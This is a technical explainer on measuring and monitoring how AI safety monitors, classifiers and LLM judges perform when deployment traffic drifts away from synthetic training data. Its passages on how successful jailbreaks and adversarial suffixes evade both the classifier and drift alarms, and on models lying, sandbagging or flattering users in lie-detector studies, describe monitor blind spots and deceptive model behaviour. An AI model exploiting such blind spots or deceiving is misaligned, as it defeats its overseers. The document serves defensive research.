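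Labelling a few examples can show whether the detected shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the deployment examples that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to deployment, then checking the evaluator's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful from harmless shifts with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. In the JSON case, if the company labelled 100 JSON requests, it would have a 97% chance of finding at least one harmful request that the monitor had missed, compared with 63% if it labelled 100 conversations chosen at random from all traffic.

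However, the company has to count the missed requests separately. Only about 3 of the 100 labelled requests are harmful, so the monitor can miss them all and still be about 97% accurate on the sample, which is higher than many monitors achieve on their own training distribution. If the company looked only at accuracy, as in the original proposal, it would judge the shift harmless.

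## Estimating the evaluator's error on deployment data

Labeling 100 JSON requests lets the company estimate the monitor's error rate on JSON requests, but not on its traffic as a whole. Because labels are expensive, the company might try to estimate the overall rate from the monitor's error rate on synthetic conversations and the measured distance between synthetic and real ones, both of which it already has.

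### Bounds based on total variation distance

We saw earlier that, under covariate shift, the monitor's error rate on real conversations exceeds its error rate on synthetic ones by at most TV.

Suppose the monitor misclassifies 5% of synthetic conversations. If the total variation distance (TV) between the datasets is 0.02, the monitor misclassifies at most 5% + 2% = 7% of real ones. But if a domain classifier separates the datasets with 95% accuracy, TV is at least 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90, so the bound is at least 95%, which is worse than the 50% error rate of a coin flip. Most text from a prompted language model is at least this easy to recognise, so the bound is useless for most synthetic training sets. Domain accuracy near 50% doesn't make the bound useful either, because it doesn't put an upper limit on TV.

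If some correct labels also change in deployment, the bound needs another term. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) adds the average difference between the synthetic and deployment labelling rules. When a conversation's text determines its label, this term is the share of synthetic conversations that would have a different correct label in deployment.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced TV with a smaller distance. Let H be the set of all monitors of one type, for example all linear probes on the activations of a given layer. For every monitor h in H,

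error of h on Q ≤ error of h on P + ½·d(P, Q) + λ

The company can measure the error on P with held-out synthetic examples.

Any two monitors in H disagree at some rate on synthetic conversations and at some rate on real ones. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of monitors in H, is ½·d. Estimating d requires no labels because it only compares monitors with each other, like the disagreement-based tests in the previous section.

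λ is the lowest value that a single monitor in H can reach for its error on P plus its error on Q. It is small if some monitor of this type would do well on both datasets.

To prove the bound, let h* be the monitor that reaches λ. Whenever h is wrong about a real conversation, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the error of h on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus their rate of disagreement on Q. That rate is at most ½·d higher than their rate of disagreement on P. On P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate no higher than the sum of their errors on P. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

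We cannot estimate λ without deployment labels, because it includes the error of h* on Q (*BP-Triplet Net for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2022). According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), λ is often assumed to be tiny but can become substantial when developers make the features of the two datasets more alike.

Suppose, for example, that every real user is a nurse who mentions a hospital, no synthetic user does, and half of the conversations in each dataset ask about a lethal dose. These questions are harmful in the synthetic data but harmless when nurses ask them, and all other conversations are harmless. A monitor that flags questions about lethal doses unless the user mentions a hospital makes no errors on either dataset, so λ is 0. However, ½·d is 1, because a monitor that flags every mention of a hospital and one that flags nothing disagree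 on all real conversations and on no synthetic ones.

Now the company deletes all mentions of hospitals to make the datasets more similar. The datasets become identical, so ½·d falls to 0. But a monitor now has to treat the nurses' questions like those of the synthetic users, so λ rises to ½. A monitor trained on the synthetic data classifies all of that data correctly but misclassifies half of the deployment traffic. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports another constructed case in which a small distance and a low error on the training distribution do not guarantee good performance in deployment.

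Even d is hard to use. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate this kind of distance from the accuracy of a domain classifier. For linear probes, the classifier has to be a network with two hidden units, one for each of the two probes that disagree. If its accuracy is a, the estimate of ½·d is 2a − 1. Timestamps have no effect on this distance only if no probe in H can detect them. If the activations encode timestamps, ½·d is close to 1, even when the deployed monitor doesn't use them.

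The bound also includes a margin for sampling error, which depends on how flexible the monitors in H are. For linear probes on 4,000 activations, the margin is 1.4 with a million unlabelled conversations from each side, which puts the limit on the error rate above 100%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 260 million conversations from each side. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for calculating an error rate.

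### Reweighting synthetic errors

Instead of limiting the worst case, the company can try to estimate the error itself. Some synthetic conversations resemble common real ones and others resemble nothing in the traffic, so errors on the former should count for more. The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the right weight. Under covariate shift,

error on Q = average over P of w(x) · e(x)

where e(x) is 1 if the monitor is wrong about x and 0 if it is right.

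For example, suppose 20% of synthetic conversations are long, compared with 50% of real ones, and the monitor is wrong about 2% of short conversations and 20% of long ones. Its error rate on the synthetic data is 5.6%. To correct for the difference in length, long conversations get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and short ones get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted error rate is 11%, which matches the monitor's error rate on real conversations.

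A domain classifier provides the weights when there is no such obvious feature. If we train it on equal numbers of synthetic and real conversations, the ideal probability that x is real is f(x) = Q(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), and so

w(x) = f(x) / (1 − f(x))

(With unequal numbers, we multiply this by the number of synthetic conversations divided by the number of real ones.) A probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. Small errors in probabilities near 1 change the weight a lot, since 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and 0.999 gives 999. The probabilities therefore have to be accurate, whereas for a C2ST they only have to be on the correct side of one half.

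A few large weights can make the estimate very noisy. The usual check is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. In the example with long conversations, 1,000 synthetic examples have an effective sample size of 640. If 10 of the 1,000 weigh 50 and the rest 0.5, it is only about 39. Those ten examples then carry half of the total weight, and a single mistake on one of them raises the estimated error by 5 percentage points.

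The estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is high. Suppose 30% of the traffic consists of JSON requests, which the synthetic data lack, and the rest has the same distribution as the synthetic data. Every synthetic conversation then gets a weight of 0.7. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full 1,000, but once we divide by the sum of the weights, the weighted estimate is the same as the unweighted one and omits every error on JSON requests. We can detect this from the average weight, which should be close to 1. An average of 0.7 means that 30% of the traffic has no counterpart in the synthetic data.

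If a timestamp separates the datasets perfectly, all of the weights are close to 0. The company can remove timestamps or estimate the weights from a more compact representation. Either approach is valid only if conversations with the same representation are equally likely to cause an error in both datasets, which is not true in the hospital example.

### Density-ratio collapse in safety classifiers

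Embeddings can cause the same failure as timestamps, as Leong found with four safety classifiers. Two have 86 million parameters and embeddings of 768 coordinates. The others are Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters and embeddings of 4,096 coordinates, and ShieldGemma, with 9 billion parameters and embeddings of 3,584. Each classifier returned a set of possible labels, and Leong chose the threshold for including a label so that about 90% of the sets contained the correct one. After a shift, Leong used a logistic regression on the embeddings to weight 300 reference examples, then computed a new threshold from the weighted examples. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

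For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the reference examples from the new ones perfectly under all three shifts tested: public jailbreak prompts, paraphrases of harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix. It gave every reference example a probability near 0 of being new, so practically all of the weights ended up at the lower limit of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, but the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which on its own would suggest that the reweighting had gone well. DeBERTa, one of the two small classifiers, was a partial exception, though 93% of its weights were still at the limit with adversarial suffixes.

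Leong then used principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings to 32 coordinates that retain most of their variation, and the regression could no longer separate the examples perfectly. On the jailbreak prompts, the share of sets with the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The effective sample size fell from 300 to about 20 for Llama Guard and about 85 for ShieldGemma, which was an improvement because the weights now carried some information. With 64 coordinates ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128 both models' weights did. Leong did not repeat the measurement on the other two shifts.

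Some of the collapse is ordinary overfitting. In a control experiment, Leong randomly split examples from the same source into groups of 300 and 200. For one of the small classifiers, the regression separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its own training data, but its AUROC on held-out data was 0.53. Even without any shift, 30% of the weights were at the lower limit. A company can avoid this by computing each example's weight with a regression trained on other examples, though this won't help if the datasets really are separable.

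This is a single-author preprint, first released in June 2026 and since revised with nineteen corrections. The reference examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so this was not a pure covariate shift. The collapse is convincing because it does not depend on the labels. The improvement with 32 coordinates is weaker evidence, and it doesn't establish that reweighting would give a correct error rate.

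### Transfer between kinds of synthetic example

Reweighting requires some unlabelled traffic, but even before launch a company can test how well its probe transfers from one kind of synthetic conversation to another. Checkervarty studied this in another single-author preprint, from October 2026, for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful to a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

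The probes used activations from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. Checkervarty tested them on fourteen datasets with 6,462 conversations in total, treating each dataset as one kind of conversation. The four kinds for high-stakes situations are chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues and tool use. The six kinds for instruction-following each have a different type of failure, such as refusing a harmless question or answering the previous question again. Four language models wrote synthetic conversations of every kind.

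The transfer AUROC T measures how well a probe trained on one kind does on the other kinds. The table gives medians.

| Concept | Trained and tested on synthetic data | Trained and tested on real data | Trained on synthetic, tested on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Harmful | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Instruction-following | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The concepts rank in the same order in every column, so the test that used only synthetic data correctly predicted which probes would transfer worst. With three concepts, though, a random ranking has a one in six chance of being right.

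T also helps decide how many examples to generate. Checkervarty fitted curves to the AUROC of probes trained on between 2 and 590 examples and calculated how many examples gave half of the eventual improvement. When all the training examples were of the kind used in the test, the median was 7 for high-stakes, 7 for harmful and 11 for instruction-following, so no concept was much harder to learn than the others. With a mixture of all kinds, the medians were 8, 18 and 117 respectively. Instruction-following probes need so many more because they learn less from other kinds of examples (see the first section).

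For K kinds, Checkervarty estimates how many times more examples a mixture needs as

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

This is 1 when transfer is perfect and K when it is no better than chance. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 kinds with real data, but for only 8 of 13 with synthetic data. The estimate was furthest off for dialogues in which the reply repeats an earlier answer, where the formula gave 3 and the measured value was 32.

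T does not predict how well a probe will perform in deployment. For high-stakes situations, T was 0.98, meaning that probes ranked 2% of synthetic pairs in the wrong order, but the same probes did so for 20% of real pairs. T also does not predict which kinds of conversation will be difficult. Even when the training set included all kinds, high-stakes probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on three of the test sets but only 0.82 on the one with tool use. For instruction-following, the correlation across kinds of conversation between T and the number of examples needed was close to zero.

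The published values also relied on some knowledge of deployment. The generators' prompts described the kinds in the test sets, and Checkervarty used real conversations from the same sources to decide when to stop training. A company without traffic would have to guess the kinds and use synthetic data to decide when to stop, and its T would not cover any kind it failed to list. Knowing the kinds helped mainly where transfer was poor. Describing them in the prompt raised the AUROC for instruction-following by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators, but by at most 0.03 for harmful replies.

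### Lie detectors trained on a model's own lies

Synthetic data can also differ from deployment data in who wrote it. Lie detectors for language models are often trained on off-policy lies, which the monitored model did not come up with itself, and these detectors generalise poorly. One explanation is that off-policy lies teach them the wrong features. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested whether training on lies the model came up with itself solves the problem.

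They collected lies from open-weight models in 12 settings. In some settings, they first asked a model a question neutrally to record what it believed, then asked again under pressure, for instance after assigning it the role of a company's spokesperson. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 checked whether the second one was a lie. In other settings, models pretended to be bad at a task, agreed with a user's mistaken opinion, or gave a false account of their reasoning. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

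AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies in the training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, hardly better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Adding more types to the training data did not help. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked well on another, but one trained on factual lies did not work on lies told in a role. Transfer depended more on surface similarity than on whether both examples were lies.

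Training on the model's own lies was therefore not enough to generalise to new types of lie. If a company makes its synthetic conversations more realistic in one respect and its domain classifier's accuracy falls, it still cannot assume that its monitor works on new kinds of harm.

Some of the shortfall may have nothing to do with distribution shift. Checking the labels with GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them, and Hopkins and colleagues found it hard to trust even their best labels. A model may also lack access to the reasons for its answers, in which case it can't learn to report them. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, λ may be large for these detectors, and making the training data more similar to deployment data would not reduce it. The experiments also used artificial settings, so they don't show how well the detectors would work in real use.

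### Labelled audits

Labelling a random sample of real conversations requires no assumption about the type of shift. Suppose people label 300 harmless conversations from the traffic and the monitor has flagged 6 of them. The estimated false positive rate p is 2%. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, is

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

with n = 300 and z = 1.96. It runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. Per 10,000 conversations, of which 9,900 are harmless, that is between about 90 and 430 false alarms, which is precise enough to plan how many reviewers to hire.

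Recall (the true positive rate) is much harder to estimate. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 300 conversations contains about three harmful ones on average and has a 5% chance of containing none. If the monitor catches two out of three, the interval for its recall runs from 21% to 94%.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the labels. The company divides the traffic into groups, labels a random sample from each, and scales each sample's result up to the size of its group. If group s has N_s conversations, and k_s of the n_s labelled conversations are harmful, the estimated total number of harmful conversations is the sum of N_s · k_s/n_s over all groups.

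For example, suppose the company runs the monitor from the previous section, which has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, on 100,000 conversations. The company labels 300 conversations from each of three groups.

| Group | Conversations | Harmful (unknown to the company) | Expected harmful among 300 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,850 | 900 | 46 |
| Scored just below the threshold | 5,000 | 80 | 5 |
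| Low score | 89,150 | 20 | 0.07 |

A purely random sample of 900 would contain about 9 harmful conversations, while this one contains about 51. If the company finds 46 among the sampled conversations that were flagged, 5 among those just below the threshold and 0 among the rest, it estimates that the full data contains 897 harmful conversations that were flagged and 83 just below the threshold. Its estimate of recall is therefore about 92%.

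The low-scoring group could still change this result. Finding no harmful conversations among the 300 labeled is compatible with a rate of up to 1%, or about 890 harmful conversations in the whole group, in which case recall could be as low as 48%. To lower that upper limit to 100, the company would have to label about 2,700 conversations from the group and find no harmful ones. Stratifying by the monitor's score therefore works well when the harmful conversations it misses score just below the threshold, but badly when they score very low, as the JSON requests did. It helps to also group conversations by other signals, such as the request's format or the domain classifier's probability.

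The company can also train the monitor on these labels, as McKenzie and colleagues did with up to 256 deployment examples. But it can't fairly measure a monitor's error on examples used to train it, so the audit needs separate ones.

### Correcting a judge's labels

A prompted judge can label far more conversations than people can, but it makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The paper's examples concern the share of a model's answers that are correct, but the formula also works for the share of conversations that are harmful.

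Let q₁ be the probability that the judge labels a harmful conversation correctly, and q₀ the same for a harmless one. If a share θ of conversations is harmful, the judge labels a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

as harmful. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The company estimates q₀ and q₁ from conversations that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose they are 0.95 and 0.90, and the judge labels 5.85% of the traffic as harmful. The corrected share is 0.0085/0.85, or 1%.

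This correction works even if the share of harmful conversations differs between the human-labelled set and the traffic, as long as the judge's error rate within each class is the same in both. Other corrections fail when the shares differ. For example, if half the human-labelled set is harmful, 94.7% of the conversations in it that the judge labels harmful really are, as are 9.5% of those it labels harmless. Applying these percentages to the judge's labels on the traffic gives a harmful share of 14.5%. Prediction-powered inference, a popular method that adds the judge's average error on the labelled set, gives 8.4%. Both methods would be right on average if the labelled set were a random sample of the traffic. Simulations by Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern, with only the formula above remaining unbiased.

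The assumption about error rates can also fail, because a judge may recognise 90% of harmful conversations written by a language model but far fewer of those written by real users. The company should therefore estimate q₀ and q₁ on real conversations.

For rare harms, the correction is also very imprecise. In the example, the estimate depends on the small difference between the 5.85% of conversations the judge flags and the 5% it would flag if none were harmful. If the company had estimated q₀ at 0.94 instead of 0.95, the formula would have given a negative share of harmful conversations. With 300 human-labelled conversations of each class, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, even if the judge labels unlimited traffic. Lee and colleagues derive a better allocation of human labels, in this case about 11 harmless conversations for every harmful one. With the same 600 labels, this reduces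 the standard error to 1.1 points.

If the company ignored the judge and had people label 600 random conversations from the traffic, the standard error would be 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge is better than human labels alone. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless conversations is better only if between 17% and 83% of conversations are harmful. If 1% are harmful, the judge would have to be right about 99% of the time. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two replies is better, and none was accurate enough for that task, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

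For rare harms, the judge is more useful for choosing which conversations people should label. Suppose it reads 10,000 conversations that the monitor did not flag, about 11 of which are harmful. If its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, it selects about 510 conversations, and 9 or 10 of them are harmful. In 510 unflagged conversations chosen at random, people would usually find at most one harmful conversation, and often none. The company should still label a random sample of the conversations that neither model flagged, because two language models may well miss the same attacks.

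## Testing a continuous stream of deployment data

A labelled audit describes the traffic the company sampled from. Afterwards, users change their habits, other programs connect to the service, and attackers look for requests that the monitor misses. The company could therefore repeat its comparison every day, or even after every conversation. It would have to decide what to compare the new traffic with and how to limit false alarms across so many tests.

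### Choosing the reference

Comparing today's traffic with the synthetic data tests whether the monitor is reading conversations unlike those it was trained on. It usually is from the first day, so the test rejects at launch and every day after, and the company learns nothing new from the alarm. The size of the gap is still worth recording, unless the domain classifier is already saturated. If the classifier's AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.90 over three months, the traffic has probably moved further from the training data.

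The alternative is to compare today's traffic with an early window of traffic that the company has accepted, such as the first two weeks after launch. This shows whether the traffic has changed since then. The generator's style no longer matters, because neither sample contains synthetic text. Before accepting the window, the company should label a sample from it and check that the monitor performs well enough on that sample. Otherwise, no alarm means only that the traffic still looks as it did at the start. For example, if 30% of requests were in JSON from the first day, the window also contains them, so the test will not flag them no matter how many the monitor gets wrong.

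Comparing new traffic with a reference that is constantly updated can miss slow changes. Suppose a new kind of conversation gains one percentage point of the traffic every month, and the company always compares this month with the last. After two years the new kind makes up 24% of the traffic, but no comparison has shown a difference of more than one point. A fixed reference avoids this problem, but harmless changes also add up against it. For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference. As a compromise, the company can update the reference only after a new labelled audit.

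### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A company that runs such a test every day for a year can expect about 18 false alarms.

Tests on overlapping windows share most of their data, so each one adds less to the total chance of a false alarm, but a company that tests after every conversation runs far more of them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect on a language model that scores answers. The model repeatedly re-scored answers from a fixed set that humans had also rated. After every new score, a z-test at the 5% level checked whether the recent gap between model and human scores differed from its starting value. In streams of only about 240 scores where nothing changed, the test still raised an alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. In streams where the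 model did change, many alarms came before the change.

The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the overall false alarm rate to 5% over 365 daily tests, a test should raise an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.014%. By the power formula, detecting a domain-classifier accuracy of 0.55 with 80% power then takes about 2,000 held-out examples per test instead of 617. The company also has to choose the number of tests in advance.

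### Testing by betting

A sequential test lets the company check the result after every conversation while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2022) used domain classifiers for sequential testing. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023) combined such classifiers with the betting approach of *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021), in which an imaginary gambler bets on where each conversation came from. The procedure below uses an early window as the reference.

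1. Start with a wealth of 1 and a classifier that gives every conversation a score of 0.
2. Toss a fair coin. For heads, take the next conversation from live traffic and set c = 1. For tails, take an unused conversation from the reference window and set c = −1.
3. Let the classifier, trained only on earlier rounds, give the conversation a score g between −1 (certainly from the reference) and 1 (certainly live).
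4. Stake a fraction λ of the wealth, chosen before this round. The wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ · c · g, so it grows if g has the correct sign and shrinks otherwise.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. Otherwise add the conversation to the training data, update the classifier and λ, and return to step 2.

If the live traffic has the same distribution as the reference, a conversation's text carries no information about the coin toss. The average of c · g is then zero and every bet is fair. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits the gambler's chance of getting rich from fair bets:

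P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting once their wealth reaches 20. The bets are fair and the wealth can't be negative, so over many repetitions the average wealth stays at 1. If more than 5% of the repetitions reached 20, the average would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The argument holds for any number of rounds, so the company doesn't have to decide beforehand how long to test. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called this result the theorem of gamblers' ruin.

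Suppose the traffic has changed, the classifier's scores are always 0.4 or −0.4, and λ is ½. Each round then multiplies the wealth by 1.2 if the score's sign is correct and by 0.8 if it is wrong. If the sign is correct 60% of the time, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.020 per round on average, and the wealth takes about 150 rounds to reach 20. At the same accuracy, a test with a fixed sample needs 153 held-out examples for 80% power. If the traffic has not changed, the wealth usually shrinks, because one gain and one loss together multiply it by 0.96.

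In practice, the gambler also has to learn the classifier and a good value of λ while betting. Podkopaev and Ramdas adjust λ after every round, between 0 and ½. Some earlier tests always staked everything, which is best if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, but the adaptive stake did better in simulations with learned classifiers. An overconfident classifier makes the gambler lose too much on its mistakes, which is a reason to train for accurate probabilities. On photographs of faces with positive and negative expressions, both the classifier test and a sequential test based on MMD eventually detected the difference every time, but the classifier test needed fewer photographs.

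The procedure tests on each conversation before training on it, so it sets no data aside. The company can switch to a different type of classifier midway without losing the guarantee. However, the procedure needs a fresh reference conversation in about half of the rounds, because the classifier may recognise a conversation it has trained on, which would make the bet unfair.

Changes long after launch are harder to detect, because by then the classifier has learned from thousands of rounds in which the origin was unpredictable, and the wealth may have shrunk. Leong tried a related betting test on the scores of safety classifiers. The test starts a new bet at every step, keeps the latest 50, and sets an alarm threshold of 1,000 for the wealth of each. For each classifier, it raised a false alarm in at most 1% of 200 streams without a shift, although its theoretical guarantee would cover only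 50 steps at a time. But it missed many real changes. When shifted prompts gradually rose to 20% of the stream, it detected the change for Llama Guard in 13% of streams, while a simpler test on a sliding window detected it in 97%.

### Leong's stream benchmark

The simpler test keeps the latest w scores and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic between them and a fixed reference, here the first w scores of the stream. It has no bound on false alarms like the one Ville's inequality gives, so Leong ran it on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest value of the statistic in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima.

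The benchmark has 800 runs, which combine four safety classifiers, five kinds of shift, windows of 100 and 200 scores, and 20 random seeds. Each stream has 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. A detection counts only if the alarm comes after the change and the test raises no alarm on a paired stream without a change. The test met this standard in 86.8% of runs. It raised an alarm on every stream with a shift, so the 106 failures were all false alarms, either before the change or in the paired stream. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100, but varied widely between classifiers and shifts. The table gives the average delay in prompts over both window sizes.

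| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long harmless wrappers | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The false alarm rate was between 2% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier, on streams without a shift, which came from the same pool of harmless prompts that Leong used to set the thresholds. DeBERTa's rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. Setting the threshold on this mixed traffic instead lowered the rate to 2.6%. A company should therefore calibrate on all the traffic its service ordinarily receives, including weekend traffic if usage differs then.

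The benchmark does not test whether the alarms coincide with a loss of accuracy. The prompts are harmless before the change and mostly harmful after it, so even a classifier that correctly gives the new prompts high scores sets off the alarm. For the long wrappers, the classifiers received only the first 1,000 characters of each text, which contained nothing harmful in two thirds of the examples.

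The test did badly on attacks that had succeeded against a classifier. Leong collected 22 attacks that had caused DeBERTa to score harmful prompts as safe, and added them to streams of harmless prompts. The test on DeBERTa's scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. This is too few attacks to establish a detection rate. The cause is the same as for the JSON requests in the earlier example, because successful attacks get scores similar to those of harmless prompts.

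### Window size

A longer window can detect smaller changes but takes longer to fill with new conversations. For a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level with a large reference sample, the measured gap between the score distributions must exceed about 1.36/√w, where w is the number of scores in the window. This threshold is 0.136 for 100 scores and 0.0136 for 10,000. A new kind of conversation that makes up 1% of the traffic can change the true gap by at most 0.01, so even a window of 10,000 would usually miss it. Repeated testing raises the threshold further. In a simulation by Leong, a window of 100 detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when a constant share of 20% or more of the scores was shifted.

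For an abrupt and complete change, the delay is roughly the window size times the threshold. If the window holds 100 scores, the threshold is 0.29, and all new scores are higher than all old ones, the statistic reaches the threshold once 29 of the 100 scores are new. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the window size, so quadrupling the window halves the smallest detectable change and doubles the delay. Doubling the window should lengthen the delay by about 41%, but Leong measured an increase of only 15%, from 39.7 to 45.6 prompts.

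The number of reference scores also affects detection. In one of Leong's experiments, shifted prompts gradually came to make up 30% of each stream. A test with 100 reference scores detected the change in 4 of 10 streams, and one with 500 detected it in all 10. Leong initially reported that a betting test did better than the sliding window in this experiment, but withdrew the claim because the betting test had used the larger reference. With equal references, the sliding window detected the change faster.

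Monitoring for changes in the share of each class should include a test on the predicted labels. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) monitored language models that choose from a fixed list of options. They compared counts of predicted labels in windows of 50 decisions, which detected 95% to 99% of the shifts in class shares that tests on confidence or embeddings had missed. Those shifts were large, with some classes 10 or 100 times as common as others. For the monitor with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate, a rise in harmful traffic from 1% to 2% increases the share of flagged conversations only from 5.85% to 6.7%. A single test needs about 4,900 conversations to detect this increase with 80% power, which is about half a day of traffic on a service with 10,000 conversations a day.

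The company can test both a short window of data to catch a sudden flood of attacks and a long one to catch slower changes, provided it splits the allowed false alarm rate between the two tests.

### When the evaluator itself changes

If the monitor is a prompted judge that the company accesses through another firm's service, an update to the judge's model can change its scores even when the traffic stays the same. Li uses a fixed set of human-rated answers, called anchors, to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the traffic. If the judge's scores on the anchors move relative to the human ratings, the judge must have changed. A betting test on the gap between these scores and ratings raised false alarms in only 3% of streams without a change.

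Li tested this with an actual model change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five ordinary items, the betting test detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on a chatbot's answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, after a median of about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

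A stricter scoring prompt caused more confusion, because it lowered the judge's scores and made the product look worse. Under Li's rule, the company blames the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or within a set number of items after it. With a limit of 300 items, the rule correctly identified a change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot's answers and in all 120 on summaries. But after a product alarm, the company has to wait up to 300 items before blaming the product. The rule also can't show whether the product got worse at the same time as the judge changed.

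### Tracking the error rate

The tests above detect changes in conversations or scores, which may not affect the monitor's accuracy. Many early methods for streams tracked the error rate, but the labels this requires are usually missing when a detector has to decide, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) supplement a few true labels with many from another model.

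1. Draw a small random sample of new conversations for people to label, and a larger one without human labels.
2. Have a second model, such as a prompted judge, label both samples.
3. On the larger sample, compute how often the monitor disagrees with the judge.
4. On the small sample, compute the monitor's error rate by the human labels minus its rate of disagreement with the judge. Add this correction to the result of step 3 to estimate the current error rate.
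5. Average the estimates since launch and subtract a margin, to get a lower limit on the average error rate that holds at all steps simultaneously with a chosen probability.
6. Raise an alarm if this limit exceeds an upper limit on the error rate before launch plus a tolerance.

Suppose that over 100 steps the monitor disagrees with the judge on 150 of 1,500 conversations, or 10%. On another 100 conversations, which people have labeled, the monitor is wrong 7 times and disagrees with the judge 9 times. The correction is therefore 7% − 9% = −2 percentage points, and the estimated error rate is 8%. This is the prediction-powered inference described in the previous section. The estimate is right on average here because people label a random sample of the traffic, and an inaccurate judge only makes it noisier. Zhang and colleagues also give the judge's labels less weight when they have recently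 helped little.

The method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and it assumes nothing about the type of shift. It can therefore detect concept shift too, provided the human labels follow the current policy. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step included one question with a true label and 15 labelled by another model. From step 200 they added questions that a larger model had answered incorrectly. The average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. With only the true labels, it came at about step 530, so the model-made labels saved about 30 true labels. With GPT-4.1, a more accurate labelling model, the alarm came at step 450 on average.

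In an image classification experiment, a method that used no true labels never raised an alarm, although the error rate had crossed the limit. Delays were long in both experiments, even though Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a false alarm probability of 25%. A company that allows only 5% would wait longer for an alarm.

Averaging since launch also makes the method slow to react to late changes. If the monitor's error rate is 5% for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 2,500 steps to exceed 7%. If the jump came after 1,000 steps, it would take 250. The company can restart the average after each audit, but it must then divide its permitted false alarm rate among the restarts.

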